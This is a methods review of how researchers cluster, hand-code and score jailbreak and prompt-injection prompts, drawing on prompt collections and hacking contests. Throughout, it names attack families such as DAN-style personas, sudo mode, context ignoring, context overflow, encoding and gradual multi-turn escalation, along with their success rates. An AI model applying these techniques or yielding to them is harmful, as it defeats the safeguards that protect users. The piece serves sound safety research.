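$$\left[\frac{6}{7} - \left(\frac{13}{14}\right)^2\right] + \left[0 - \left(\frac{1}{14}\right)^2\right] \approx -0.010$$

and dividing them into A–B–C and D–E gives

$$\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{9}{14}\right)^2\right] + \left[\frac{1}{7} - \left(\frac{5}{14}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.031$$

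D goes in a group with E, even though D has three links to the other messages and only one to E. Messages with many links would often be linked to one another by chance, so each of those three links counts less toward modularity than E's only link.

No program could try every possible division of 1,405 prompts. The Louvain algorithm takes a shortcut:

1. It puts every prompt in a group of its own.
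2. It visits the prompts one at a time and moves each into the neighbouring group that raises modularity the most, if any move raises it. It repeats this until no move helps.
3. It shrinks each group to a single point, adds up the links between groups, and goes back to step 2 with the smaller graph.
4. It stops when no merger raises modularity.

The grouping is usually good but isn't guaranteed to be the best possible, and it can depend on the order in which the algorithm processes the prompts.

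### What a score of 0.851 means

Shen and colleagues compared Louvain with three other algorithms on the same graph:

| Algorithm | How it forms groups | Groups | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvain | Moves points between groups, then merges groups | 131 | 0.851 |
| Label propagation | Each point repeatedly takes the commonest label among its neighbours | 140 | 0.845 |
| Greedy modularity | Merges whichever two groups raise modularity most | 130 | 0.843 |
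| Girvan–Newman | Removes the links that carry the most shortest paths | 127 | 0.803 |

They chose Louvain because it had the highest modularity. The other algorithms' counts are close to 131, which is mildly reassuring, although two algorithms can find the same number of groups and put different prompts in them. The comparison also doesn't test whether 0.5 was a good threshold, since all four algorithms used the links selected by that threshold. A different threshold could change the number of families more than a different algorithm would.

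The high modularity of 0.851 is good evidence that jailbreak prompts come in sets of near copies, but it doesn't show whether the prompts in a set use the same technique, or whether two sets use different ones. Modularity only measures how neatly the links divide, and the links only record similar wording. A graph made of ten equal pieces with no links between them scores 0.90, whatever the points stand for. A collection of cake recipes or chain letters would probably score high too, because people copy those and change a few words.

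Modularity has another awkward property, which is that the division of one part of a graph depends on the size of the rest. If a single link joins two groups, merging them raises modularity whenever

$$K_1 K_2 < 2m$$

In Shen and colleagues' graph, $2m$ is about 9,000 if every link counts equally. Suppose there are two sets of ten prompts, where each prompt links to all the others in its own set and one stray link joins the sets. The link counts of the prompts in each set add up to 91. Since $91 \times 91 = 8{,}281$, which is less than 9,000, merging the sets would raise the algorithm's score. In a graph with half as many links, the algorithm would keep them apart. Whether two sets of prompts count as one family can therefore depend on how many unrelated prompts the researchers collected.

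### How the largest families got their names

Shen and colleagues report that 90.84% of the communities, or 119 of 131, have fewer than nine prompts. That should leave 12 with nine or more, but they report 11 and don't explain the difference. They studied those 11 in detail.

Louvain numbers the groups but doesn't describe them, so the researchers had to work out what the prompts in each group had in common. They started by ranking keywords by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which favours words that are frequent in one group and rare in the others. A persona's name that appears often in only one group therefore scores higher than "the", which appears in all of them.

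They also picked out the most central prompt in each community, using closeness centrality. In its usual form, the closeness of prompt $u$ in a group of $n$ prompts is

$$C(u) = \frac{n-1}{\sum_{v \neq u} \ell(u,v)}$$

where $\ell(u,v)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from $u$ to $v$. In the five-message example with a threshold of 0.5, A links directly to B, C and D, so its closeness is 3/3 = 1. C needs two steps to reach D, so its closeness is 3/4. A would represent the group (tied with B), and anyone who named the group after A would describe the kitten message wrongly.

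In each central prompt, the researchers gave darker shading to the phrases that recurred most across the community. They then read the prompts and named the communities by hand: Basic, Advanced, Toxic, Start Prompt, Exception, Anarchy, Narrative, Opposite, Guidelines, Fictional and Virtualization.

A central prompt represents some of these families much better than others. The average closeness within a family ranges from 0.463 to 0.975. When a family's score is near 1, almost every prompt is a variant of every other. The family with the lowest score is one of the two that appear only on FlowGPT. Its prompts are typically about two links apart, if each link counts as one step, and those at opposite ends of a chain may share little text.

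The names also follow different principles. "Toxic" describes the content of the answers, since these prompts demand profanity, and "Narrative" describes their format. "Start Prompt" refers to how the prompt opens, while "Basic" and "Advanced" are judgements of sophistication. The software grouped these prompts by wording, but a reader who sees only the names could easily mistake them for a list of techniques.

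### One idea in several wordings

Edit distance finds copies and edited versions of a text but misses the same idea in new words. The keyword lists suggest that this happened with DAN. Shen and colleagues put the original DAN prompt and its close variants in the Basic community, but "dan" is among the top ten keywords of four of the 11 communities, and "betterdan" is a keyword of a fifth. Someone sorting by persona might well put much of this material in one family.

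Length alone can separate two versions of a prompt. Turning a short text into a long one takes at least as many insertions as the difference in length, so under the common conversion above

$$s(a,b) \leq \frac{\text{length of the shorter text}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

If someone copies a prompt word for word and adds new text longer than the original, the similarity falls below 0.5. Prompts in Basic average 426 tokens and those in Advanced average 934. Token counts are only a rough guide to the number of characters, but a pair with these average lengths could score at most about 0.46, even if the longer prompt contained all of the shorter one. Moving a paragraph from the beginning to the end also counts as many edits, though it doesn't change how the prompt works.

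Grouping prompts by wording can also put different techniques in one family. Shen and colleagues found four in the Advanced family: telling the model to disregard earlier instructions, claiming a privileged mode, making false claims about the model's knowledge, and demanding an answer to everything. Grouping by wording can't separate these techniques because users copy them together.

The method is still well suited to tracing a particular text as people copy it from one site to another, which was one of Shen and colleagues' aims, but it is much less suited to counting how many ideas people have had.

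### Grouping techniques by meaning

The obvious remedy is to compare meanings, and the usual tool for this is an embedding. An encoder, a model trained for the purpose, turns a text into a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

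$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A good encoder should place "who did it" near "name the killer" and both of them some way from "name the kitten".

Shen and colleagues also embedded their whole prompts, though they didn't use the embeddings to build families. Most jailbreak prompts had embeddings close to those of ordinary prompts about games, players and stories, many of which ask ChatGPT to play a character. The embeddings reflected the subject of the text, and a role-play jailbreak has much the same subject as a harmless game.

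Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by separating the techniques from the prompts before embedding anything. They started with single-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept those where OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the user's message or the reply. Many of these were plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. To remove them, they gave every prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the prompts whose replies were labeled harmful by Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The idea is that even a lightly trained model refuses many plain requests, so a prompt that gets through probably contains a jailbreak technique. This filter discards jailbreaks that failed on Tulu2-7B and keeps plain requests that the model answered. About 16,850 prompts remained.

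The researchers then read about 200 of the prompts, defined 35 techniques, and gave GPT-4 the definitions as a starting list. For each prompt, GPT-4 had to state the underlying request plainly and identify every technique, whether or not it was on the list. It also had to quote the relevant passage, explain why the technique applied, and define any new technique. GPT-4 identified 105,438 techniques, an average of 6.26 per prompt.

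Many of these were duplicates under different names, so Jiang and colleagues ignored the names, embedded the definitions, and clustered them with a similarity threshold of 0.75. This left 5,688 clusters. Some describe techniques that the researchers say nobody had documented systematically, such as opening with a content warning or treating the subject as a joke.

An average prompt contributes to about six clusters, so this method provides a vocabulary for describing prompts rather than assigning each one to a family. That fits what Shen and colleagues saw in Advanced, where one text combined several devices. Researchers can also use the method to recognise the same device in two prompts that share no sentences.

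The count of 5,688 clusters is probably much higher than the number of distinct techniques. LMSYS-Chat-1M gave 2,526 clusters and WildChat gave 3,903 when they were clustered separately, for a total of 6,429. Clustering them together removed only about 740. If each cluster were a distinct technique, we would expect users of two general chatbot services to share more of them. It seems more likely that GPT-4 described similar techniques in slightly different ways, and the threshold put them in separate clusters, than that the two groups of users differed this much.

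The average of 6.26 may also be too high. The researchers ran the same extraction on samples of 500 prompts from each of three public safety-training datasets, which they consider not adversarial enough. GPT-4 still found between 1.77 and 2.07 techniques per prompt. Some of those prompts may contain mild jailbreaks, but GPT-4 was probably also counting ordinary features of a request, such as its tone or format, as techniques.

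Jiang and colleagues argue that chat logs contain a richer set of techniques than published jailbreak templates. The logs yielded 11 times as many clusters as a set of 666 DAN-type templates, but they also contained 25 times as many prompts. The templates used slightly more techniques per prompt, with an average of 6.57. The logs may still be more varied, but showing this would require samples of the same size.

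### Can embeddings recover how an attack is built?

Jiang and colleagues needed GPT-4 to extract the techniques first. Embedding whole templates in a way that reflects how they are constructed would be cheaper, and Damianakis and Psounis tested whether this works. They studied prompt injections from research benchmarks, so their results apply to wild jailbreaks only by analogy.

One study used 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks and replaced each payload with a placeholder so that the encoder couldn't group templates by what they requested. A language model had already labelled each template with every technique it contained, from a list of 34. The 631 different combinations of labels served as the reference groups.

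The researchers embedded the templates with an encoder called F2LLM, once normally and once with an instruction to represent a text's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic or task. They also tried another encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They then ran k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a fixed number of clusters around central points, without giving it the labels. They set the number of clusters to 33 because 33 of the techniques occurred in these templates.

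To compare the clusters with the reference groups, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI):

$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_1 + H_2) - E[I]}$$

$I$ measures how much we learn about a template's label combination from knowing its cluster. $E[I]$ is the value of $I$ we would expect from random groups of the same sizes, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ measure the information needed to specify a template's cluster and its label combination, respectively. An AMI of 0 is what we would expect by chance, and an AMI of 1 means the clusters match the label combinations perfectly.

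The encoder with the instruction scored 0.514, about halfway between the two. For comparison, Damianakis and Psounis scored a simple rule that groups templates by benchmark. They repeated the tests without ASB, a benchmark that supplied 2,000 of the templates. The encoder scores are averages over five runs.

| Grouping | AMI, all templates | AMI without ASB |
|---|---|---|
| F2LLM with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.37 |
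| F2LLM without it | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Same benchmark | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The instruction clearly helped on the full set. But ASB's templates are five wrappers, each repeated with 400 different tool names, so they are near copies that edit distance would also find. Without these templates, the best encoder beats the same-benchmark rule by only 0.05.

Damianakis and Psounis then counted how often pairs of templates landed in the same cluster. With the instruction, pairs that used the same techniques did so 47.8% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.2% of the time if they came from different benchmarks. The rate for random pairs was 4.8%. Each benchmark has its own writing style, and the encoder responded to that style far more than to the shared techniques. The method was meant to look past wording, but it failed in the same way as the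 one that splits DAN across several communities.

The templates also did not divide naturally into 33 clusters. HDBSCAN, which chooses the number of clusters itself and leaves out points that fit nowhere, found only two in the best encoder's output, with an AMI of 0.093.

Damianakis and Psounis attribute the moderate scores to the encoders, because two runs of their labelling model agreed almost completely. The labels may also lower the scores. When the first author labelled 300 records by hand, the set of techniques he assigned matched the model's exactly in only 56% of cases. The AMI calculation treats any difference in the set as a different group, so even a perfect encoder would lose some agreement.

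Wild jailbreaks might be somewhat easier to group than these templates, because users copy prompts between sites, so a prompt's wording is less closely tied to its source. Testing this would require wild prompts with reliable technique labels, which someone has to define and check by hand.

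## How do researchers sort prompts by hand, and do they agree?

Researchers who sort prompts by hand usually have to invent the categories first. Most use a version of open coding, a method that social scientists use for interviews and other texts:

1. Several people read the same prompts separately and write a short label, or code, for what each prompt seems to be doing.
2. They compare their labels, merge the ones that mean the same thing and split the ones that cover too much.
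3. They write the remaining labels and their definitions into a codebook.
4. They label all the prompts again with the codebook.

One reader might label the librarian prompt "librarian", another "pretends to be somebody" and a third "imaginary country". They then have to decide whether the persona and the country are two techniques or one. Nothing in the prompt determines the answer, so two careful teams can end up with different codebooks.

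### Ten patterns from 78 prompts

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) classified 78 prompts that appeared on Jailbreak Chat between February and April 2023. Three of the researchers labelled the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide. They met to resolve their differences, revised the list of patterns and labelled all the prompts again. After the second round they agreed on ten patterns.

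They grouped the patterns into three types by the intention behind the prompt. Pretending prompts change the setting of the conversation but keep the forbidden question. Attention-shifting prompts also change the task, so that the model answers while doing something else, such as translating. Privilege-escalation prompts are meant to remove the restrictions outright.

The scheme is multi-label, so a prompt can count under several patterns. Liu and colleagues don't list the number of prompts in each pattern, but we can calculate it from the number of tests they ran.

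| Type | Pattern | General idea | Prompts (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Character role play | The model adopts a persona | 70 |
| Pretending | Assumed responsibility | The model takes on a responsibility | 62 |
| Pretending | Research experiment | The request is part of an experiment | 2 |
| Attention shifting | Text continuation | The model continues a text | 3 |
| Attention shifting | Logical reasoning | The model reasons its way to the answer | 2 |
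| Attention shifting | Program execution | The model works out what a program would do | 2 |
| Attention shifting | Translation | The model translates a text | 1 |
| Privilege escalation | Superior model | The model acts as a more powerful one | 10 |
| Privilege escalation | Sudo mode | The model enters a mode with an administrator's powers | 2 |
| Privilege escalation | Simulate jailbreaking | The model acts out being jailbroken | 2 |

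Pretending occurs in 76 of the 78 prompts (97%), privilege escalation in 14 (18%) and attention shifting in five (6%). Liu and colleagues think the last two are rarer because they take more skill. For example, hiding a request in a translation task requires knowing two languages. That may be part of the reason, but pretending is also a very broad category. Because it covers nearly every prompt, it does little to distinguish them.

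The two most common patterns appear in 70 and 62 of the 78 prompts, so at least 54 prompts contain both. Six of the ten patterns appear in only one or two prompts each, including simulate jailbreaking, which had the highest success rate in Liu and colleagues' tests.

### Five categories from 448 prompts

For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues gathered 448 prompts from FlowGPT, Jailbreak Chat, GitHub, Reddit and Discord. They left out prompts with negative votes and kept every version of well-known prompts such as DAN. Three researchers read the prompts separately, drafted categories and patterns, and refined them together until they agreed on a codebook. Two coders then used it to label the prompts.

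| Category | Patterns | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI simulation | Superior mode (the model acts as a version of itself with more privileges); opposite mode (it reverses its normal behaviour); alternate model (it imitates an invented AI) | 218 | 48.7% |
| Role play | Defined persona (the model plays a character with set traits); imagined scenario (the request belongs to a fictional situation) | 141 | 31.5% |
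| Structured response | Language translation (the answer must be in another language); text continuation (the prompt supplies the opening of the answer); program execution (the request sits inside code) | 42 | 9.4% |
| Hybrid strategies | Any combination of the others | 37 | 8.3% |
| Disguised intent | Research and testing (the user claims to be studying the model); joking pretext (the user claims to be joking) | 10 | 2.2% |

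Most of Yu and colleagues' patterns have close equivalents in Liu and colleagues' list, but the larger groups are different. Yu and colleagues treat DAN as a simulated AI and use "role play" only for other characters and scenarios. This is one reason role play makes up only 31.5% of their prompts, while pretending occurs in 97% of Liu and colleagues'. Role play and virtual AI simulation together make up 80% of Yu and colleagues' prompts.

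The teams also differ about what counts as a combination. At least 69% of Liu and colleagues' prompts contain two patterns, but Yu and colleagues put only 8.3% of theirs in the hybrid category. Both teams drew on Jailbreak Chat, so the prompts probably didn't differ this much. More likely, Yu and colleagues' coders saw one technique where Liu and colleagues saw a persona plus a responsibility.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether people would write prompts that the codebook didn't cover. They asked 92 participants, half self-rated novices and half self-rated experts, to make GPT-3.5 write a fake news story, without showing them any examples of jailbreak prompts. Some novices came up with a pattern missing from the codebook, which presents the request as a way to keep somebody safe. The researchers named it "protective imperative" and placed it under disguised intent, the smallest category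 in their collection.

This suggests that a codebook built from shared prompts describes the habits of people who share prompts. Of the 46 experts, 41 imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, while the novices' prompts were more varied. Disguised-intent prompts in the collection average 40 words, compared with 359 for virtual AI simulation. People may not think a short excuse is worth posting as a template. But the participants all had the same task, so we can't tell from this study how common such excuses are in general.

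### How often two readers agree

Shen and colleagues had three labellers, so they used Fleiss' kappa. For two labellers, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa. It corrects for chance in the same way, but works out the chance agreement $p_e$ from each reader's own use of the categories:

$$p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the share of prompts that the first reader put in category $k$, and $b_k$ is the second reader's share.

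Suppose two readers sort 100 prompts for the detective-novel chatbot into "persona" and "story":

| | Reader B: persona | Reader B: story | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: persona | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Reader A: story | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 80 of the 100 prompts, or 0.80. Chance agreement is $0.82 \times 0.78 + 0.18 \times 0.22 \approx 0.68$, and kappa is $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.38. Kappa is low because both readers label about 80% of prompts as personas, so they would agree on most prompts by chance. If each reader had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would be 0.50 and the same 80 matches would give a kappa of 0.60.

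Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal for a pattern as common as Liu and colleagues' character role play. Two people who applied that label at random to 70 of the 78 prompts would agree 82% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that they reached a consensus but give no kappa, so we don't know how often they disagreed before they talked, or whether a fourth reader with the same codebook would choose the same labels.

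Among these hand-coding studies, only Yu and colleagues report agreement on the family label itself, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.873. They don't specify whether it refers to the five categories or the ten patterns. If it refers to the categories, and both coders used them in the proportions in the table, the coders agreed on roughly 92% of the prompts, compared with about 35% expected by chance.

This is strong agreement for a scheme with such blurred boundaries, but the coders still disagreed on about 37 prompts. That is as many as the whole hybrid category contains and nearly four times as many as disguised intent. The coders could have disagreed about most prompts in a small category and still achieved a high overall kappa. A separate agreement figure for each category would show whether they did.

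Near-duplicate prompts probably raise the agreement score as well. Yu and colleagues note that many DAN-type prompts differ only in the name of the fictional model. Two coders who agree about one of these will almost certainly agree about the rest, so the score is based on fewer than 448 independent judgements.

Not all kappas in the field measure agreement about families. Shen and colleagues' 0.925 measures agreement on whether a prompt is a jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 for three annotators who labelled models' responses to malicious questions.

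### Asking the people who write the prompts

Liu and colleagues had to infer the intention behind each prompt from its text. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave and asked them directly about their intentions (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each to recommend others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

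The interviews produced almost 27 hours of video. Inie and colleagues attached 265 different tags to passages in the transcripts, clustered the tags, and checked the result against the interviews. They ended up with 35 techniques grouped into 12 strategies.

| Category | General idea | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Change the form of the text | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylising |
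| Rhetoric | Use methods that might persuade a person | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning |
| Possible worlds | Describe a world with different rules | Emulation; world building |
| Fictionalising | Borrow existing genres or characters | Switching genres; re-storying; role-playing |
| Stratagems | Take advantage of how the model works | Scattershot; meta-prompting |

Some of these leave no trace in a prompt. Scattershot, for instance, means generating the answer again, starting a new conversation or raising the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random. A prompt posted on a forum looks the same whether it worked on the first attempt or the twentieth. Meta-prompting means asking the model for suggestions, and a reader of the final text may not be able to tell that a model helped write it. Some interviewees also worked up to a request gradually over several messages,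 which a collection of single prompts can't capture.

The interviews also help explain why collections are incomplete. Most participants kept no organised record of their prompts, and most of the hobbyists spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Participants were mainly motivated by curiosity, fun and concern about the technology, though some did it for work or for attention online.

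Some techniques in the list are also used for purposes other than getting around a refusal. One interviewee wrote to the model like a professor setting an assignment because he thought this made its answers more accurate. Inie and colleagues list this technique as "claim authority". The list also includes formal language and giving examples, which are ordinary advice for writing prompts. Anyone who uses the list to count techniques in a text will therefore find some in harmless requests.

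Inie and colleagues don't report how many people used each technique because they wanted to discover what people do, and for that purpose they consider a rare method as interesting as a common one. We therefore can't learn from their categories which families are most common. They also give no agreement figure. Three people shared the coding, one of them an interviewee who joined after the first three interviews, and the first author coded the last 13 interviews alone.

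The interviewees were also unusual in that they attacked models openly. They described their intentions as harmless, though Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The interviewees probably have little in common with the couple of hundred people who repeatedly used the Narotica prompt in WildChat.

In a later version of their paper, Inie and colleagues argue that subsequent taxonomies confirm their findings because most of the categories overlap. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because categories with similar names can hold different prompts. For example, Inie and colleagues class DAN as role-playing, while Yu and colleagues class it as virtual AI simulation. The schemes also share sources. Even professional attackers told Inie and colleagues that they had built up their methods from posts on Twitter, and the same ideas were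 circulating on the sites where other researchers collected prompts.

### Applying an old codebook to newer prompts

Most codebooks date from the first year or so of jailbreaking. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* adds five patterns to Liu and colleagues' original ten by labelling newer prompts. Two of the new patterns, gameplay and contrastive prompts (which ask for several answers to compare), count as pretending. Two others, contradiction and complexity, count as attention shifting.

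The fifth, ethical appeal, gives the model a moral argument for breaking its rules. The researchers added it as a fourth type, alongside pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation. It closely resembles the protective imperative, which Yu and colleagues treated as a kind of disguised intent.

The new counts differ sharply from the old ones for several patterns:

| Pattern | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Extended list, 2025 |
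|---|---|---|
| Character role play | 70 | 112 |
| Assumed responsibility | 62 | 12 |
| Superior model | 10 | 38 |
| Simulate jailbreaking | 2 | 34 |
| Sudo mode | 2 | 22 |

Assumed responsibility was almost as common as role play in 2023, but about a ninth as common in the extended list. Users may have stopped writing such prompts, but it seems at least as likely that the new labellers understood the category differently, because neither study defines it precisely. The 2025 study also describes superior model and simulate jailbreaking in identical words, so its definitions don't distinguish them. It doesn't report how many people labelled the prompts or how often they agreed, so it is impossible to separate a change in the prompts from a change in how they were labelled.

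Another oddity in the counts is that all 13 patterns with any prompts have an even number of them, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The researchers made altered copies of prompts by translating them into Spanish and back and then replacing words with synonyms. The table may count one altered copy alongside each original, in which case the hand-labelled set is half as large as it looks.

The researchers then trained a classifier for each pattern, using a small language model called BERT, and used the classifiers to label the remaining prompts. They report an accuracy above 80% for every label, but a classifier can reach that on a rare pattern without ever detecting it. At least 112 prompts had labels, and only ten were ethical appeals, so a classifier that never used that label would have been right at least 91% of the time.

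The study's main experiment used these machine-made labels to remove one pattern at a time from a detector's training data, to test whether the detector could recognise an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak. It missed 8% of ethical appeals and 0% to 4% of each of the other four patterns tested. But any ethical appeal that the classifier had failed to label would have stayed in the training data, so the patterns may not have been as unfamiliar as intended.

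### Labelling by language models

A chat model can apply a codebook without special training. Researchers give it the definitions and a prompt and ask which categories fit. This makes it practical to label far more prompts than people could read. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 in much this way to find jailbreak techniques in chat logs.

*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) uses six language models to label each prompt and keeps the label with the most votes. The categories are mostly subjects of attack, such as phishing and password cracking, so they describe the payload more than the template. The researchers checked the categories by calculating Fleiss' kappa for each one separately, a method that would work equally well for families. The models agreed much better on narrow categories such as phishing (at least 0.60) than on broad ones such as malware (0.37).

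Two human experts then labelled 300 of the prompts. For half of these, at least five of the six models had agreed on a label, and for the other half, the winning label had only three votes. This gave the experts plenty of doubtful cases to examine, but estimating accuracy on the full set requires reweighting the results.

The models agreed well with one another about remote code execution (running a program on somebody else's computer), but it was among the categories with lower agreement in the human audit. Models that learned from similar text may misread a category in the same way, so a large majority of their votes doesn't prove that the label is right.

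*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 between researchers and a model judging whether responses were unsafe. They agreed on 91% of these judgments, and the researchers calculated kappa by assuming that chance agreement was 50%. If both the researchers and the model had labeled most responses safe, or most unsafe, chance agreement would have been higher and kappa lower, as in the example with the two readers.

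Running the same model twice is an even weaker check, because it can repeat its mistakes. Damianakis and Psounis's labelling model matched its own earlier labels far more often than it matched the first author's, though some of the mismatches with him may be his errors rather than the model's. A second human labeller would have helped show which were his.

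## What do prompt-hacking competitions add?

People who post jailbreak prompts on forums rarely say how often a prompt failed or how many versions they abandoned first. In prompt-hacking competitions, the organisers set everyone the same kind of goal, choose the models, and log every attempt with its result. Because the logs include failures, researchers can calculate how often a technique works as well as how often people use it. But entrants write prompts to suit the contest's rules, and most contests test prompt injection, so the results may not apply to jailbreaks.

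### HackAPrompt

More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries entered HackAPrompt, which ran in May and June 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten challenges. In each one, the organisers gave a model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence or suggesting a film title, and left a gap in the instructions for the entrant's text. The entrant had to make the model drop the task and output one exact phrase or reveal a hidden key. A program could check the result, and nobody had to produce anything harmful.

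Entrants could attack GPT-3, ChatGPT or FlanT5-XXL, an open model. Within a few days they had solved nine of the ten challenges. Nobody solved the last one, which accepted only emojis.

The prizes were worth $37,500 in total. The score for each successful prompt was

$$s = w\,d\,(100{,}000 - |p|)$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the prompt in tokens, $d$ is the difficulty of the challenge from 1 to 10, and $w$ is 2 for ChatGPT and 1 for the other models. Shorter prompts therefore scored higher, though it is unclear by how much, because the paper's worked example uses 10,000 in place of 100,000. A 500-token prompt loses 0.5% of the maximum score under the formula and 5% under the example.

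Entrants could test prompts in a practice area before submitting them for a score, and the organisers published both sets.

| Dataset | Prompts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice area | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Scored submissions | 41,596 | 34,641 | 83.2% |

(A datasheet in the same paper gives larger totals, 589,331 and 58,257.) The contest's two success rates differ because entrants mostly submitted prompts that had already worked. Forum collections probably resemble the submissions more than the prompts from the practice area, which is one reason they tend to overstate how well jailbreaks work.

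The practice figure, by contrast, understates how often serious attempts succeeded, because some of the failures weren't serious. Schulhoff and colleagues found repeated entries and strings of random characters in the data.

### Where the 29 techniques came from

Schulhoff and colleagues began their list of 29 techniques with those in earlier papers, including the study of 78 prompts by Liu and colleagues. They merged techniques that had two names, added attacks from the contest that nobody had described before, and chose one definition for each technique.

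They then recorded two relations between techniques. One technique can be a type of another; for example, deliberate misspelling is a type of obfuscation. A technique can also contain others, as when a "special case" attack includes a plain instruction, which it usually does, along with a claim that special rules apply. This describes combined attacks better than Yu and colleagues' single hybrid category, because it shows which techniques were combined.

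To find out which techniques were common, the researchers had GPT-4 label 1,000 prompts. Its labels matched their own about 75% of the time. Almost every prompt contained a simple instruction or a compound one (two or more instructions together). Those two labels are about as uninformative as Liu and colleagues' broad "pretending" category.

The paper is inconsistent about which technique came next. The text lists context ignoring, which tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions, but the chart's caption lists context continuation, which adds a new demand to the model's existing task. Either way, a small difference between the two wouldn't mean much, because a quarter of the labels are in doubt.

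The new techniques included the special case attack and the defined dictionary attack, which gives the model a list of inputs and the answers it should return. Another was context overflow, which makes a prompt so long that the model has room for only a very short reply. This helped entrants because ChatGPT tended to keep writing after the required phrase, and any extra text made the attempt fail. The winning team wrote in its report on the contest that it struggled for a long time to remove a single full stop.

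The scoring rules also made context overflow worthwhile. A 4,000-token prompt that beat ChatGPT would outscore a very short one that beat another model, whether the penalty followed the formula or the worked example. Context overflow may be rare outside contests, because someone who wants a chatbot to write a forbidden story has no reason to care about a trailing full stop.

We also can't treat 29 as the number of techniques that entrants used. The list includes some that the researchers took from the literature, and they describe one, based on rare tokens that confuse a model, as theoretical.

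### Seven families from a classroom contest

One contest comes much closer to testing jailbreaks. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) asked 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The researchers divided the students into groups and gave each group tasks from a set of nine, such as eliciting gender bias, obtaining harmful information or extracting a hidden word. The students had two hours each and worked mostly in Italian. They produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

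The researchers based their scheme on earlier classifications and refined it using what they saw in the contest. It has seven families, each with several techniques. They labelled the conversations by hand and gave most of them more than one label.

| Family | General idea | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | The model plays a role, or the request has a fictional or harmless-looking setting | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
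| Goal conflict | A second goal competes with the model's safety training | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Complicated or distracting text surrounds the request | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | The user argues, pleads or applies pressure | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | False facts, bad examples or gradual steps distort the conversation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | The request appears in an altered form | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
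| Privilege escalation | The user claims that the model is in a special mode | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| *Automatic attacks* | The user tries a string that a program found earlier | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| *No technique* | The user simply asks | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The last two rows lie outside the seven families. "Data poisoning" normally means tampering with a model's training data, but Giarrusso and colleagues use it for tampering with the conversation.

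Impersonation and fiction appears in 51.0% of the conversations, more than any other family. Data poisoning has the highest success rate of the seven, and encoding and obfuscation has the lowest. A rough 95% range for a rate $p$ based on $n$ conversations is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which gives about 12% to 22% for data poisoning and 5% to 14% for encoding. These ranges overlap, and they are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, but 48 people produced all of them.

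The labels also overlap. Conversations that used any technique belong to nearly two families on average, and a successful conversation counts as a success for each of its families, so the rates don't isolate the effect of one family. The most successful pair of techniques, demanding that the answer begin in a certain way and mixing legitimate with harmful goals, succeeded in only six of 20 conversations.

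Success rates also depended on the task. Students succeeded 48% of the time when they had to make the model break an arbitrary restriction in its instructions, so a family they used often on this task would look strong for that reason alone. Giarrusso and colleagues exclude this task when they call DAN the most effective combined strategy, with seven successes in 22 conversations (31.8%).

Many of the successes weren't jailbreaks in the sense of getting a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Three of the nine tasks involved breaking an arbitrary restriction, revealing a hidden word or extracting the model's instructions. When the researchers set these tasks aside for a later experiment, 91 of the 185 successful conversations remained.

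The row for bare requests is useful because forum collections have nothing like it. Students succeeded in 6.4% of the conversations where they simply asked and in 14.2% of the others. The 6.4% isn't a true baseline rate, because the students chose when to simply ask and may have done so more on some tasks than on others.

The low rate for encoding may be partly due to the model used. An encoded request can succeed only if the model can decode it, and a model as small as Minerva-7B may often fail to. The ranking might be different for a larger model.

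The contest's clearest advantage over forum data is that it recorded whole conversations, with about three attacking messages in each. The forum studies could easily have missed data poisoning, the family with the highest success rate in this contest, because it includes approaching a request in small steps.

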